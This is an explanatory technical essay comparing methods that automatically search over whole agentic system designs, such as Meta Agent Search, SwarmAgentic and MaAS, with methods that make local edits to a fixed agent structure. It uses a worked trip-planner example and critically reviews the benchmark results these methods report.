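# Searching over whole agentic system designs compared with editing a fixed agent structure

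## What an agentic system is made of, and how a search can change it

An agentic system is a language model together with the prompts, tools, steps and code it uses to carry out a task. The model turns one text into another, and the rest of the system determines what text goes in, what happens to the text that comes out, and when to call the model again or stop. Engineers have mostly built the rest of the system by hand, reading failed runs, rewording prompts, adding steps and trying again. Since about 2023, researchers have also been giving this job to language models. Their methods differ in how much the model may change at once. Some have it write complete new systems and keep the ones that score best. Others keep one structure and have the model make small edits to it. The choice affects how well the system performs for what it costs, and how easily a person can follow what changed between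 versions.

The code around the model is its harness. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, list seven jobs for it: running the loop of model calls, offering tools, assembling each input, storing memory, shortening the context when it gets too long, handing work to sub-agents, and enforcing permissions while keeping logs. Papers use terms loosely here. Wei and colleagues count prompts as part of the harness, while Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call everything around the model a scaffold. A system also has a structure, which papers often call its workflow or topology. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, use "structure" to mean the parts or agents in a system, the dependencies among them, and the routes that information takes between them.

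Retraining the model can also improve a system, but the methods compared here leave its weights frozen. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower but more stable, and changes to the system around the model as faster and easier to reverse. Frozen weights also suit people who use a model through an API and can't access its parameters. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model. That figure is a ratio between two harnesses, so it could reflect a very bad harness as easily as a very good one.

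### A trip planner and three changes to it

A small system that plans trips can serve as an example. A traveller asks for four days in Lisbon for at most 900 euros, with no museums on Monday, when many are shut. The code looks up prices and puts them in a prompt. In the writing step, the model uses that prompt to draft a day-by-day plan. In the checking step, the model gets the request and the draft, with the instruction "List any problems with this plan." If it lists any, the code sends the draft back to the writing step once and returns the revised plan. Planning a trip therefore takes two model calls, or three if the draft is revised.

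Here are three ways to change it.

| | Reworded checker prompt | Added budget check | Three planners and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | The instruction becomes "Check opening days and travel times, and quote any line that is wrong" | A few lines of code add up the prices in the draft and pass the total to the checker | Three planners write a plan each, then each reads all three plans and votes for one |
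| What stays | Both steps, their order, the writer's prompt | Both steps and both prompts | The model and the price lookup |
| Model calls per trip | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 6 |

Rewording the prompt is a local edit, meaning a bounded change to one part of an existing system that leaves the rest as it was. The budget check is also a local edit, even though it changes the structure by adding a step and passing new information to the checker. Local edits are therefore not limited to prompt changes, though papers sometimes blur this distinction.

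A whole-design search method can replace an entire system, including its structure, in one step. For example, it might replace a design that includes a checker with one in which three planners vote on a plan. Without the checker, the new design can miss errors that the old one caught. If all three planners schedule a museum visit for a Monday, when the museum is closed, the vote won't remove it. If the old design handled the same request correctly, this failure is a regression.

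### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the problem into three parts. The search space is the set of systems that a method can represent. A method that can alter only prompts cannot find the three-planner design, because that design lies outside its search space. The search algorithm chooses which candidate to try next, and has to balance refining good designs against trying unfamiliar ones. The evaluation function scores each candidate, usually by its accuracy on a set of example tasks.

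Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, write the same thing as an equation. For a task $T$, a search space $S$ and an evaluation function $G$, the aim is the workflow

$$W^{*} = \arg\max_{W \in S} G(W, T).$$

Their full space allows every model call its own model, prompt, temperature (the setting for how random the output is) and output format, and allows any code to connect the calls. The search they actually run fixes the model, temperature and format, leaving prompts and connecting code. Lee and colleagues make the frozen model explicit. They look for the harness

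$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau \sim p_M(H,x)} \; r(\tau, x),$$

where $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the record of one run on it, and $r$ is the score of that run. The model $M$ appears only as a fixed condition. The search runs over $H$ alone.

Nobody can compute either maximum, because the average runs over every task the system might meet, so a search has to use a sample. The search chooses among candidates by their score on a set of validation tasks, called the validation score, and a separate set of unseen test tasks then gives a fairer estimate. The samples can be small. For a set of grid puzzles, Hu and colleagues used 20 validation questions, each worth five percentage points, and 60 test questions, and ran each agent on them five times. Repeating the runs reduces the noise from the model's random sampling, but not the chance that those 20 validation questions happen to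 suit one design.

Larger samples cost more money. Shang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSquare*, put the cost of testing one simple GPT-4o agent on a benchmark of simulated household tasks at around $60. At that rate, a search over a hundred candidates would cost about $6,000 in testing alone. Their method uses another model to predict how well a candidate will perform, so the search can skip unpromising ones.

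The evaluation function can also penalise running costs. Yue and colleagues write the general objective as quality minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. Suppose the original trip planner has a quality score of 0.70 and uses three calls, while the three-planner version has a quality score of 0.74 and uses six. The new design ranks higher if $\lambda$ is zero, but at 0.02 per call the original ranks higher, by 0.64 to 0.62. Hu and colleagues optimised only performance and left cost for future work, so their search does not favour the cheaper of two equally accurate agents.

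### Three questions that the contrast runs together

Search methods can differ in three separate ways: what they may change, how much they change in one step, and what they keep between steps. People tend to combine these differences into a single choice between searching over whole designs and making local edits.

The narrowest searches change only the wording of prompts. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, in which a model writes new prompts based on earlier ones and their scores. *GEPA* (2025) also describes a prompt optimiser, for systems with one or more prompts, but its model reads records of whole runs and describes in words what went wrong. GPTSwarm, a 2024 system, can change both the prompts and the links between agents, as *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Optimising the links may help less than it seems to. *Multi-Agent Design*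 (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that GPTSwarm's link optimisation mostly removed links from a fully connected graph, which reduced running costs more than it improved task performance.

AgentSquare allows larger pieces to change. It divides an agent into four slots, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, each with a fixed interface. Shang and colleagues took modules from 16 published agents, which gave 1,050 possible combinations before the search wrote any new modules. In *EvoFSM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) represent the agent as a finite state machine, which is a set of named states with rules for moving between them. They allow only a short list of operations on it.

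The methods with the widest search spaces search over programs. Hu and colleagues point out that a language like Python can express any computation, so their search space contains, in theory, every possible agentic system. In practice, their method, Meta Agent Search, has a meta agent (the model that proposes designs) write one function inside a fixed framework of under 100 lines. *SwarmAgentic* (2025) also varies whole systems, adjusting a population of them together.

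How much a search changes in one step is separate from how much of the system it is allowed to change. OPRO can replace every word of a prompt in one step, but it can change only the prompt. In Meta-Harness, the whole program is open to change, and the coding agent that proposes new versions chooses between a local edit and a larger rewrite. Lee and colleagues set no rule about which earlier version the agent should start from, and found that it often started from a strong one anyway.

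Methods differ greatly in how much they keep. Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one candidate yields about 2,000 tokens of material in OPRO's largest setting, 8,000 in GEPA's, and up to 10 million in their own. Keeping more seems to help, at least in their method. In a text-classification experiment, they let the proposer read earlier code and scores but no records of the runs, and the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries raised this only to 34.9%, while with the raw records it was 50.0%. The experiment varied only what the proposer could read, so what a method keeps mattered on its own here. However, the experiment covered only one kind of task and one proposer.

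The table compares nine methods on the three questions. In the table, an archive is a stored set of earlier designs and their scores. A Pareto frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure.

| Method | What may change | What one step does | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | One prompt | Writes new prompts | A list of earlier prompts and scores |
| GEPA | The prompts of a given system | Revises prompts after reading runs | A Pareto frontier of attempts |
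| GPTSwarm | Prompts and links between agents | Adjusts prompts or links | The current graph and its prompts |
| AgentSquare | Modules in four fixed slots | Swaps or rewrites modules | A pool of modules and tested agents |
| EvoFSM | States, transitions and instructions | Applies a named operation | Past successes and failures |
| AFlow | Prompts and the code that connects calls | Revises a chosen earlier workflow or a blank template | A tree of versions and what each change did |
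| Meta-Harness | The program around the model | Makes a local edit or a full rewrite | All code, scores and run records |
| Meta Agent Search | The function that defines the agent | Writes a complete new agent | An archive |
| SwarmAgentic | The whole system | Updates each system in the population | The population |

Searching over whole designs and editing a fixed structure are two ends of a range, and several methods are hard to place on it. AFlow could in principle write almost any workflow at any step, but it works by revising an earlier one. Even Meta Agent Search reuses a good deal from earlier designs. Hu and colleagues traced the feedback mechanism in their best puzzle-solving agent to ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, so the new design was partly a recombination of old ones. Sources also differ on how to classify these methods, as the survey by Yue and colleagues lists AFlow as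 optimising the graph, while AFlow's own definition of its search space includes the prompts.

This confusion matters when someone claims that one approach beats the other. Hu and colleagues compare Meta Agent Search with OPRO and attribute its higher scores to learning every component of the agent, while OPRO learns only the prompt. That may well be right, but an agent that can redesign its own workflow can also make many more model calls per question than one with only an improved prompt. Those extra calls could also explain the higher scores, and comparing final scores can't show which explanation is correct.

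### One design per task, or one per query

Most of these methods search once and then use the best design they found for every request of that type. The same trip planner would handle a weekend in one city and a three-week rail journey for five people. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called MaAS, which chooses a design when each request arrives.

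MaAS starts from a set of operators, which are ready-made procedures such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between several model calls. It arranges them in layers. Each layer has a probability distribution over the operators, which depends on what the earlier layers contain. Together, these distributions form the "agentic supernet", which represents a huge number of possible systems. Only one of these systems runs on a given query.

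A small trained network, the controller, picks the design for each query. It converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and gives every operator a score. It then adds operators to the layer, highest score first, until their combined score passes a threshold, and moves to the next layer. One operator is an early exit, which ends the design when the controller picks it. In the trip-planner case, a simple weekend might get one writing call and an exit, while the rail journey gets several planners, a vote and a check.

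Training needs queries $q$ with known answers $a$. For a sampled system $\mathcal{G}$, MaAS maximises the expected value of

$$U(\mathcal{G}; q, a) - \lambda \, C(\mathcal{G}; q),$$

where $U$ measures performance and $C$ the cost in tokens. It samples several systems and gives each a weight: its share of the success minus $\lambda$ times its share of the cost. The probabilities then shift towards designs with high weights. Operators contain text and outside tools, so ordinary gradients don't work on them. For those, a language model writes a critique and proposes changes to the prompt, the temperature or the operator's internal steps. The language models keep their weights throughout.

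In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, MaAS had accuracy 0.54% to 11.82% above that of existing multi-agent systems, at 6% to 45% of their inference cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its training cost was 15% of AFlow's and its inference cost was 25% of AFlow's. The saving makes sense, since easy questions no longer go through steps that only hard ones need. But the cost ratios compare MaAS with other multi-agent systems, some of which make dozens of calls per question, so they are little help in judging how it compares with one well-worded prompt.

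Adapting a design to each query doesn't require large changes. EvoFSM also adapts to each query, but through its short list of operations. The system runs, a critic checks the answer for failures, and up to three rounds of edits follow. Both approaches make the system harder to inspect, because today's request may run on a different design from yesterday's.

### Baselines and benchmarks

An elaborate system should at least beat simple baselines. The simplest is to prompt a model once and take its answer. With chain of thought (CoT), the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Chain of thought with self-consistency (CoT-SC) collects several reasoned answers from one model and takes the majority answer. It works best when answers are easy to compare, such as numbers. Five drafts of a Lisbon itinerary will rarely agree word for word, so the three-planner design needs an explicit vote.

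In self-refinement, the model criticises its own answer and tries again. The original trip planner is a simple example of this. In debate, several model instances answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. Hu and colleagues start their search with CoT, CoT-SC, self-refinement and debate in the archive, and also use them as baselines.

These are the main benchmarks on which researchers test such systems.

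| Benchmark | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answers to grade-school maths word problems |
| MGSM | The same kind of problem in several languages |
| MATH | Solutions to competition mathematics problems |
| AIME | Whole-number answers to harder competition problems |
| DROP | Answers that require counting or arithmetic over a passage |
| HotpotQA | Answers that combine several Wikipedia paragraphs |
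| MMLU | Multiple-choice answers across dozens of subjects |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice answers to graduate-level science questions |
| ARC | The rule behind a few coloured grids, applied to a new grid |
| HumanEval | Python functions that pass hidden tests |
| MBPP | Short Python programs that pass tests |
| SWE-bench | Fixes for real issues in software repositories |
| TerminalBench-2 | Multi-step tasks on a computer's command line |
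| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text simulation |
| GAIA | Answers that need web search, files and other tools |
| TravelPlanner | Multi-day itineraries within a budget and other limits |

All of them grade the output of a run, whether that is an answer, a program or a finished task, rather than the design that produced it. Yue and colleagues want papers to report the workflow, the number of calls and the cost alongside the score, because a higher score could come from a better structure, more computation or unreported retries.

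## The case for writing a new agent program at every step

Hu and colleagues think a search should write the whole agent as a program instead of improving one part of an agent someone has already designed. They argue from the history of machine learning, from what a programming language can express, and from how an agent's parts affect one another. They built Meta Agent Search to test the idea. Their experiments date from 2024 and mostly used GPT-3.5 to run the agents, so the scores are a poor guide to what works now.

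### The argument from history

Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system. When that failed, they designed feature detectors by hand, such as HOG and SIFT, and had an algorithm learn how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the entire system, and the learned systems worked better. Clune finds the same pattern in speech recognition and translation. By 2019 it had extended to the design of neural networks, where an automatic search had produced the best network on ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark.

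Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, attributes this to the falling price of computation. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first, but progress then levels off, whereas search and learning keep improving as computing power grows. His examples include the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, and Go, which followed the same pattern about 20 years later.

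Hu and colleagues, who include Clune, expect learned designs to replace hand-made ones in agents too, including chain of thought, self-refinement and debate. They add that many useful building blocks probably remain undiscovered, and that finding and combining them by hand would take a long time.

This is a decent argument for automating agent design, but it doesn't show how much a search should change at once. OPRO also searches automatically, as does any method that tries small edits and keeps the ones that score better. Sutton's lesson may even count against elaborate agents in general. A committee of reviewers written in Python, for example, encodes knowledge about how to solve problems, and a stronger model may not need it.

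Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tried picking neural network designs at random and stopping the weak ones early. On two standard benchmarks, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method at the time. So when an automatic search finds a good design, its success may be due to the range of possible designs and the amount of testing, rather than to how it chooses the next candidate. For agents, the equivalent check would be to have the same model write 30 agents without seeing earlier results, then keep the best.

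### What code can express, and why parts may need to change together

Hu and colleagues search over code because a program can change every part of an agent, including its tools. Methods that rewire a graph of model calls usually leave the tools unchanged. They also chose code because language models are good at writing it, so the search can draw on what the model already knows, whereas the model would know much less about a graph format invented for one project. Programs can also call existing libraries, so the search doesn't have to rebuild tools such as search engines and document retrievers. Finally, people can read code, which Hu and colleagues expect to help with debugging and safety.

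The argument about parts affecting one another goes back to Clune, who points out that a module can work well with some building blocks and badly with others. This can keep a search from finding a better design. Suppose the trip planner scores 70. Changing only the checker, so that it returns numbered errors, lowers the score to 68 because the writing step is designed to take a paragraph. Changing only the writing step, so that it takes numbered errors, gives 69. Making both changes gives 76. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will reject each change and stay at 70, while one that writes a new program can make both changes together.

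This is a problem for greedy editing of one part at a time, but a local edit could also change both prompts together, or the search could keep a slightly worse version for another round. Rewriting everything also has a drawback, because if a new program changes six things and the score rises, nobody knows which of them helped.

### How Meta Agent Search works

Within its fixed framework, the meta agent writes a single function, "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. The framework handles the model calls, and each call can have its own role, temperature and output fields.

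1. **Seed the archive.** The archive starts with the hand-made baselines, such as CoT and debate. On ARC these included Quality-Diversity, a method that collects varied answers and combines them.
2. **Propose an agent.** The meta agent gets the framework code, a description of the task and the whole archive. It writes out an idea, gives the agent a name and implements it as a forward function. The prompt asks for "interestingly new" agents and suggests borrowing from academic papers, including papers in other fields.
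3. **Reflect twice.** In the first round, the meta agent compares its proposal with the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough, and looks for mistakes. In the second round, it checks the code again against a list of common errors.
4. **Test and repair.** The agent runs on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message and tries to fix it, up to five times.
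5. **Store the result.** The agent and its score go into the archive, and the next iteration begins.

Hu and colleagues describe both rounds of reflection as a way to ensure novelty, but the prompt for the second round deals only with the code.

The search has no rule about which earlier agent to build on, and designs with poor scores stay in the archive, where the meta agent can still take ideas from them. But the meta agent learns little about why a design did poorly, because it gets the score but not the records of the runs. Hu and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method and suggest letting the meta agent read detailed logs.

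### What the search found on ARC

Hu and colleagues used ARC puzzles from the easier public set, with grids of at most five by five cells. The agents had to write code for the rule behind each puzzle and could run that code on the example grids before answering. The meta agent, GPT-4o (May 2024), designed agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The search lasted 25 iterations, and one run of search and evaluation cost about $500.

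In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote a design that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best, and many later designs reused it. The best agent later combined three ideas that had appeared separately. Iteration 5 introduced several kinds of feedback, iteration 11 added experts that judge particular traits, such as efficiency or simplicity, and iteration 12 added feedback in the style of a human reviewer. None of these scored highly when they first appeared.

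The best agent writes five candidate programs and drops any that fail every example. A human-like reviewer and experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity then comment on each remaining program. The agent revises each program three times and passes the best three to a final call, which writes the answer.

This history supports keeping weak designs, since a search that kept only its top scorer would have lost the ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, but it doesn't show that those ideas raised the score. ARC checks only the output grid, so efficiency and readability don't count. Before each revision, the published code joins the reviewers' comments, splits them into single words, removes the duplicates and puts the remaining words back in no fixed order. The model that revises the program therefore gets a jumble of words instead of the reviewers' sentences. Hu and colleagues report no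 test without the reviewers. Most of the agent's score may come from having five attempts, a tool that checks them, and several chances to revise.

The archive may not help much either, since *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reported that a meta agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none.

The gain on ARC is also small in absolute terms. The best agent scored 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for CoT-SC, the strongest hand-made agent on GPT-3.5. That is about eight correct answers instead of five on 60 test questions, and the 95% intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the test questions and reported the three with the highest test accuracy, which favours agents that got lucky on those questions. The best agent also takes a lot of compute to run. If all five candidates survive, the published code makes 41 model calls per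 puzzle, whereas CoT-SC takes five samples and at most one more call to combine them.

### Comparison with prompt optimisation

Hu and colleagues ran separate 30-iteration searches on DROP, MGSM, MMLU and GPQA, using the same pair of models. Each run cost about $300, mostly for testing candidates. They used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions for each benchmark except GPQA, which had 32 and 166. They compared the results with those of hand-made agents and OPRO.

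*Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes OPRO, whose standard setup has a model read the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores, and three example questions, then write eight new instructions. Google's PaLM 2-L model answered 71.8% of GSM8K questions correctly with "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with the best instruction OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

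The table gives test scores with 95% confidence intervals. The DROP column shows F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct answer. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Method | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made agent | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 31.6 ± 3.2 |
| OPRO | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 |
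| Meta Agent Search, seeded archive | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 67.5 ± 3.3 | 68.5 ± 3.3 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |

With a seeded archive, Meta Agent Search beat OPRO by 10.3 points on DROP and 22.8 on MGSM, well outside the confidence intervals. On MMLU and GPQA the gaps were only 2.0 and 1.7 points, and the intervals overlap, so we can conclude very little from those two results. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 often lacked the knowledge to answer the MMLU and GPQA questions, while on DROP and MGSM it knew enough but made mistakes. That seems plausible, since an extra check can catch arithmetic errors but can't supply facts the model lacks.

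A result on MGSM also favours changing the structure. Debate, a hand-written design outside OPRO's search space, scored 39.0 without any search, while OPRO's best instruction scored 30.6.

Extra model calls could still explain these gaps, both for debate and for the searched agents. In one agent from the GPQA search, four experts answer the question, each critiques the other three answers, each revises its own, and a final call decides the answer. This takes 21 calls per question, compared with one for an OPRO instruction.

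The search budgets are also unclear. OPRO runs for 200 steps by default, which would produce up to 1,600 instructions, but Hu and colleagues don't give the settings they used. Beating OPRO also doesn't mean beating local edits in general. A closer test would keep the debate agent's structure, tune all its prompts with a later optimiser such as GEPA, and give both searches the same budget.

### Starting from an empty archive

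To test whether the search only refines the hand-made agents in its archive, Hu and colleagues ran it with no agents to start from. It still beat the best hand-made agent on all four benchmarks, though the intervals again overlap on MMLU and GPQA. It did slightly worse than OPRO on GPQA.

On MGSM, the search with an empty archive scored 67.5, compared with 53.4 for the seeded one. Hu and colleagues suggest that, without examples to copy, the meta agent tried a wider range of ideas. That could be right, but the intervals only cover uncertainty in a given agent's test score, not how much the result would change if someone ran the whole search again. Two searches with the same settings might also end up 14 points apart, and in that case neither the advantage of seeding on DROP nor its disadvantage on MGSM would be strong evidence about the effect of seeding.

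Even with an empty archive, the search can draw on prior knowledge. GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of chain of thought and debate, and its prompt describes it as "deeply familiar with prompting techniques".

### Transfer to other tasks and models

If a design works on tasks and models it was not selected for, its score is less likely to be due to luck on a few validation questions. Hu and colleagues ran the three best MGSM agents on other benchmarks without further search.

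The best of the three also outscored the best hand-made agent on other maths problems. The gain was largest on GSM8K (69.5% against 43.6%), whose problems are the most similar to MGSM's. On GSM-Hard, a harder relative of GSM8K, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. The gains were smaller on two easier sets of word problems, SVAMP (82.6% against 78.5%) and ASDiv (91.8% against 89.2%), where the hand-made agents had less room to improve.

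Outside maths, the results are mixed and show no design that helps everywhere. On DROP, the three agents scored 70.4 to 71.9, above every hand-made agent but well below the 79.4 from a search on DROP itself. On MMLU, only one of the three beat the best hand-made agent. On GPQA, all three scored below the best hand-made agent, at 28.6% to 29.9% against 31.6%. Hu and colleagues describe the GPQA result as matching the hand-made agents, which is fair because the intervals overlap.

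They also moved the three best ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to other models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with self-refinement and CoT for comparison.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Self-refinement | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
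| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

On every model, at least one searched agent beat self-refinement, by a large margin on GPT-4o, but the agents' ranking changed between models. The agent with the jumbled feedback, which came first on GPT-3.5, fell slightly behind plain self-refinement on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent that came third on GPT-3.5, which has a simpler feedback mechanism and does more refinement, came first on all the other models. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-3.5 was bad at judging its own answers and needed more elaborate help. Alternatively, the three agents may have been about equally good on GPT-3.5, where only a point separated them. Either way, a search on one model may pick the wrong design for another.

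Switching to a stronger model also raised the score more than the search did. GPT-4o with plain chain of thought scored 17.7%, higher than the best agent the search found using GPT-3.5. A team with $500 to spend in 2024 might have done better paying for a stronger model than searching for a design, at least if it had only a few puzzles to solve.

### Being able to write a design and finding it

The search space contains every possible agent, including the bad ones, but Meta Agent Search tries only 25 or 30 programs, so the result depends heavily on what the meta agent tends to write. In practice, it wrote committees, expert reviewers and peer review, which look a lot like the published designs of the time. Python can express stranger designs, but that matters little in a search this short.

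Even small search spaces can be hard to search. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports GSM8K accuracies of 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% for "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% for an instruction that combined the two. If combining two decent instructions can lower accuracy that much, a program with a dozen prompts and some untested code between them can fail in many more ways. It can also crash, so Meta Agent Search needs its repair step.

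Better models could change this in either direction. A meta agent that writes better code should waste fewer attempts, and might find designs that GPT-4o would never propose. But a better model inside the agent also makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less for a clever structure to correct. Results from GPT-3.5 can't show which effect is larger.

Hu and colleagues tested only single-step questions, which the agent answers after making its calls, without having to deal with an outside environment that changes as it works. Their results therefore don't show how well the approach works on tasks such as repairing a software repository, where an agent has to choose what to read, recover when a tool fails and avoid breaking code that already works. Writing a whole new program might help more on these tasks because there is more to design, but it might help less because each test takes longer and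 costs more, so the same budget covers fewer attempts. Hu and colleagues left tasks of this kind to future work.

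## Swarm and evolutionary search over populations of systems

Meta Agent Search writes one new agent at a time, while SwarmAgentic and several newer methods test and revise a population of a handful of complete systems side by side. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual evolutionary version, in which the search scores every system and keeps the better ones. It makes new systems from these by changing one (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover).

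### Why keep several systems at once

Speed is one reason. Tests of different systems don't depend on each other, so five can run at the same time.

A population can also get a search out of a dead end. In the earlier example, numbered errors helped the trip planner only if two steps changed together. In a population, one system might have used numbered errors from its first draft, and the search can copy them into the others. Some methods deliberately preserve variety. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) mentions MAP-Elites, which keeps a range of solutions instead of converging on one. For trip planners, that could mean keeping both the best planner that uses two calls and the best one that uses ten, even if one scores higher than the other.

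The drawback is that each system gets fewer revisions. A budget of 50 tests allows 50 successive revisions of one system, but only ten each for five systems. If good designs come from many small corrections, repeatedly revising one system could produce a better design.

### Particle swarm optimisation

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995, taking the idea from flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each candidate solution is a "particle". It has a position, which is a list of numbers, and a velocity, which determines its next move. Without the indices for particle and step, the two update rules in *SwarmAgentic* are

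$$v' = \omega v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x),$$

$$x' = x + v'.$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are a particle's current position and velocity, and $x'$ and $v'$ are the new ones. The particle's best position so far is $p$, and the best position any particle has reached is $g$. The weight $\omega$ sets how much of the current velocity carries over, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly the two best positions pull the particle. The factors $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random.

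Suppose we tune only how many hotels the trip planner looks up. One particle has just moved from 8 hotels to 10, so its velocity is 2. Its own best result came at 8 hotels and the swarm's best at 20. With $\omega = 0.5$, $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and both random factors at 0.5, the new velocity is $1 - 1 + 5 = 5$, and the particle moves to 15.

The particle makes this move even if 15 turns out to be worse than 10. The search stores the best positions separately, so it keeps them even when a particle passes through poor solutions, which can lead to better ones.

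### From numbers to written plans

SwarmAgentic applies the same scheme to agentic systems. A position is now a written description of a system's roles and the workflow that puts them in order. Each role has a name, a responsibility and a policy, which is its list of instructions. Each step of the workflow assigns one role and specifies its input and required output. A language model turns the description into Python code that runs the steps.

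*SwarmAgentic* starts its search with no example agents. A model writes the first systems from the task description, at low, medium and high temperatures so that some are more conventional than others. The opening prompt still steers the design strongly, with instructions to create highly specialised roles and a final role that combines their work. All the winning systems shown in the paper are chains of specialists, and this structure probably comes partly from the prompt.

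A velocity is a written plan of changes. The two rules become

$$v' = \mathrm{LLM}_{\mathrm{vel}}\big(c_f r_f F,\; c_p r_p P,\; c_g r_g G\big),$$

$$x' = \mathrm{LLM}_{\mathrm{pos}}(x, v').$$

Both functions are calls to a language model. The term $F$ covers the parts of the last plan that failed to fix a flaw. A model writes the suggestions $P$ after comparing the current system with the particle's best version, and the suggestions $G$ after comparing it with the swarm's best.

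The method only loosely resembles ordinary particle swarm optimisation, in which the old velocity keeps a particle moving in the same direction. Here, the old velocity mainly supplies a list of changes not to repeat. The formula keeps the weights and random factors, but the published prompt for writing the plan includes none of them, so how much each influence counts depends on the model.

### One update of the trip planner

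To see how one update works, suppose one system in the swarm is the original trip planner, which has a writing role and a checking role and gets four of nine practice requests right.

1. **Find the flaws.** A model looks at the failed plans and traces two problems to the system: plans go over budget, and museums turn up on Mondays.
2. **Look at failed changes.** The last plan told the checking role to "watch the budget", and the next Lisbon trip still cost 960 euros. The model rules out more rewording of that kind and suggests a new role that lists every price and writes out the total.
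3. **Compare with the system's own best.** An earlier version got five requests right. Its writing role had to check opening days before placing a visit, and a later revision dropped that line. The model suggests restoring it.
4. **Compare with the swarm's best.** Another system gets six right and settles the hotel before it plans any sightseeing. The model suggests adding a hotel step.
5. **Write the velocity.** A further call merges the three suggestions into one plan.
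6. **Apply it.** The last call writes out the new system, and a model compiles it into code.

The new planner has four steps instead of two. Each step calls a role, so a model now adds up the prices, whereas the budget check in the opening example used a few lines of code. If the new planner gets only three requests right, the stored best score stays at five, but the next update still starts from the new planner.

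The prompt in step 6 requires the model to keep every role that the plan doesn't mention, word for word, and to change only the policy of a role that the plan modifies. The plan can add, modify or delete roles, add, delete or reorder steps, and adjust what a step receives or produces. So although SwarmAgentic searches over whole systems, after the first drafts it produces each new one through a set of local edits, whereas Meta Agent Search writes a complete new system at each step.

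Moving "towards" the best system is also vague when the positions are text. In a worked example from a travel-planning search, the model quoted the best system's plan integrator, which was instructed to review the whole plan, and then proposed a new role, a Quality Assurance Specialist. The new role may have been a good idea, but it did not necessarily make the two systems more alike.

### Results on planning, writing and maths

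*SwarmAgentic* uses five particles and ten iterations in its searches, with GPT-4o-mini writing and revising the systems. The table gives test scores with GPT-4o running the finished systems. A language model scores creative writing from 1 to 10, and the other rows are percentages. In SPP, one model plays several personas.

| Task | Direct prompt | Strongest baseline | SwarmAgentic |
|---|---|---|---|
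| TravelPlanner | 2.2 | 8.9 (Meta Agent Search) | 32.2 |
| Trip planning | 3.7 | 4.4 (self-refinement) | 13.1 |
| Meeting planning | 45.0 | 50.0 (CoT) | 56.0 |
| Calendar scheduling | 43.0 | 66.0 (Meta Agent Search) | 82.0 |
| Creative writing | 6.3 | 7.6 (SPP) | 8.5 |
| MGSM | 87.3 | 87.3 (direct prompt) | 88.4 |

The paper's headline figure is a 261.8% relative gain over Meta Agent Search on TravelPlanner, from 8.9% to 32.2%. On 180 test requests, that means about 58 acceptable plans instead of 16, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. With GPT-3.5, the rate was 3.3%, compared with 1.1% for Meta Agent Search, so a relative gain of 200% amounts to four extra plans.

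On MGSM with GPT-4o, the gain over a direct prompt was about nine questions out of 800, which could easily be noise. With GPT-3.5, the gain was large, from 28.1% to 65.6%. GPT-4o could already solve most of these problems unaided, so a better system had little room to raise the score.

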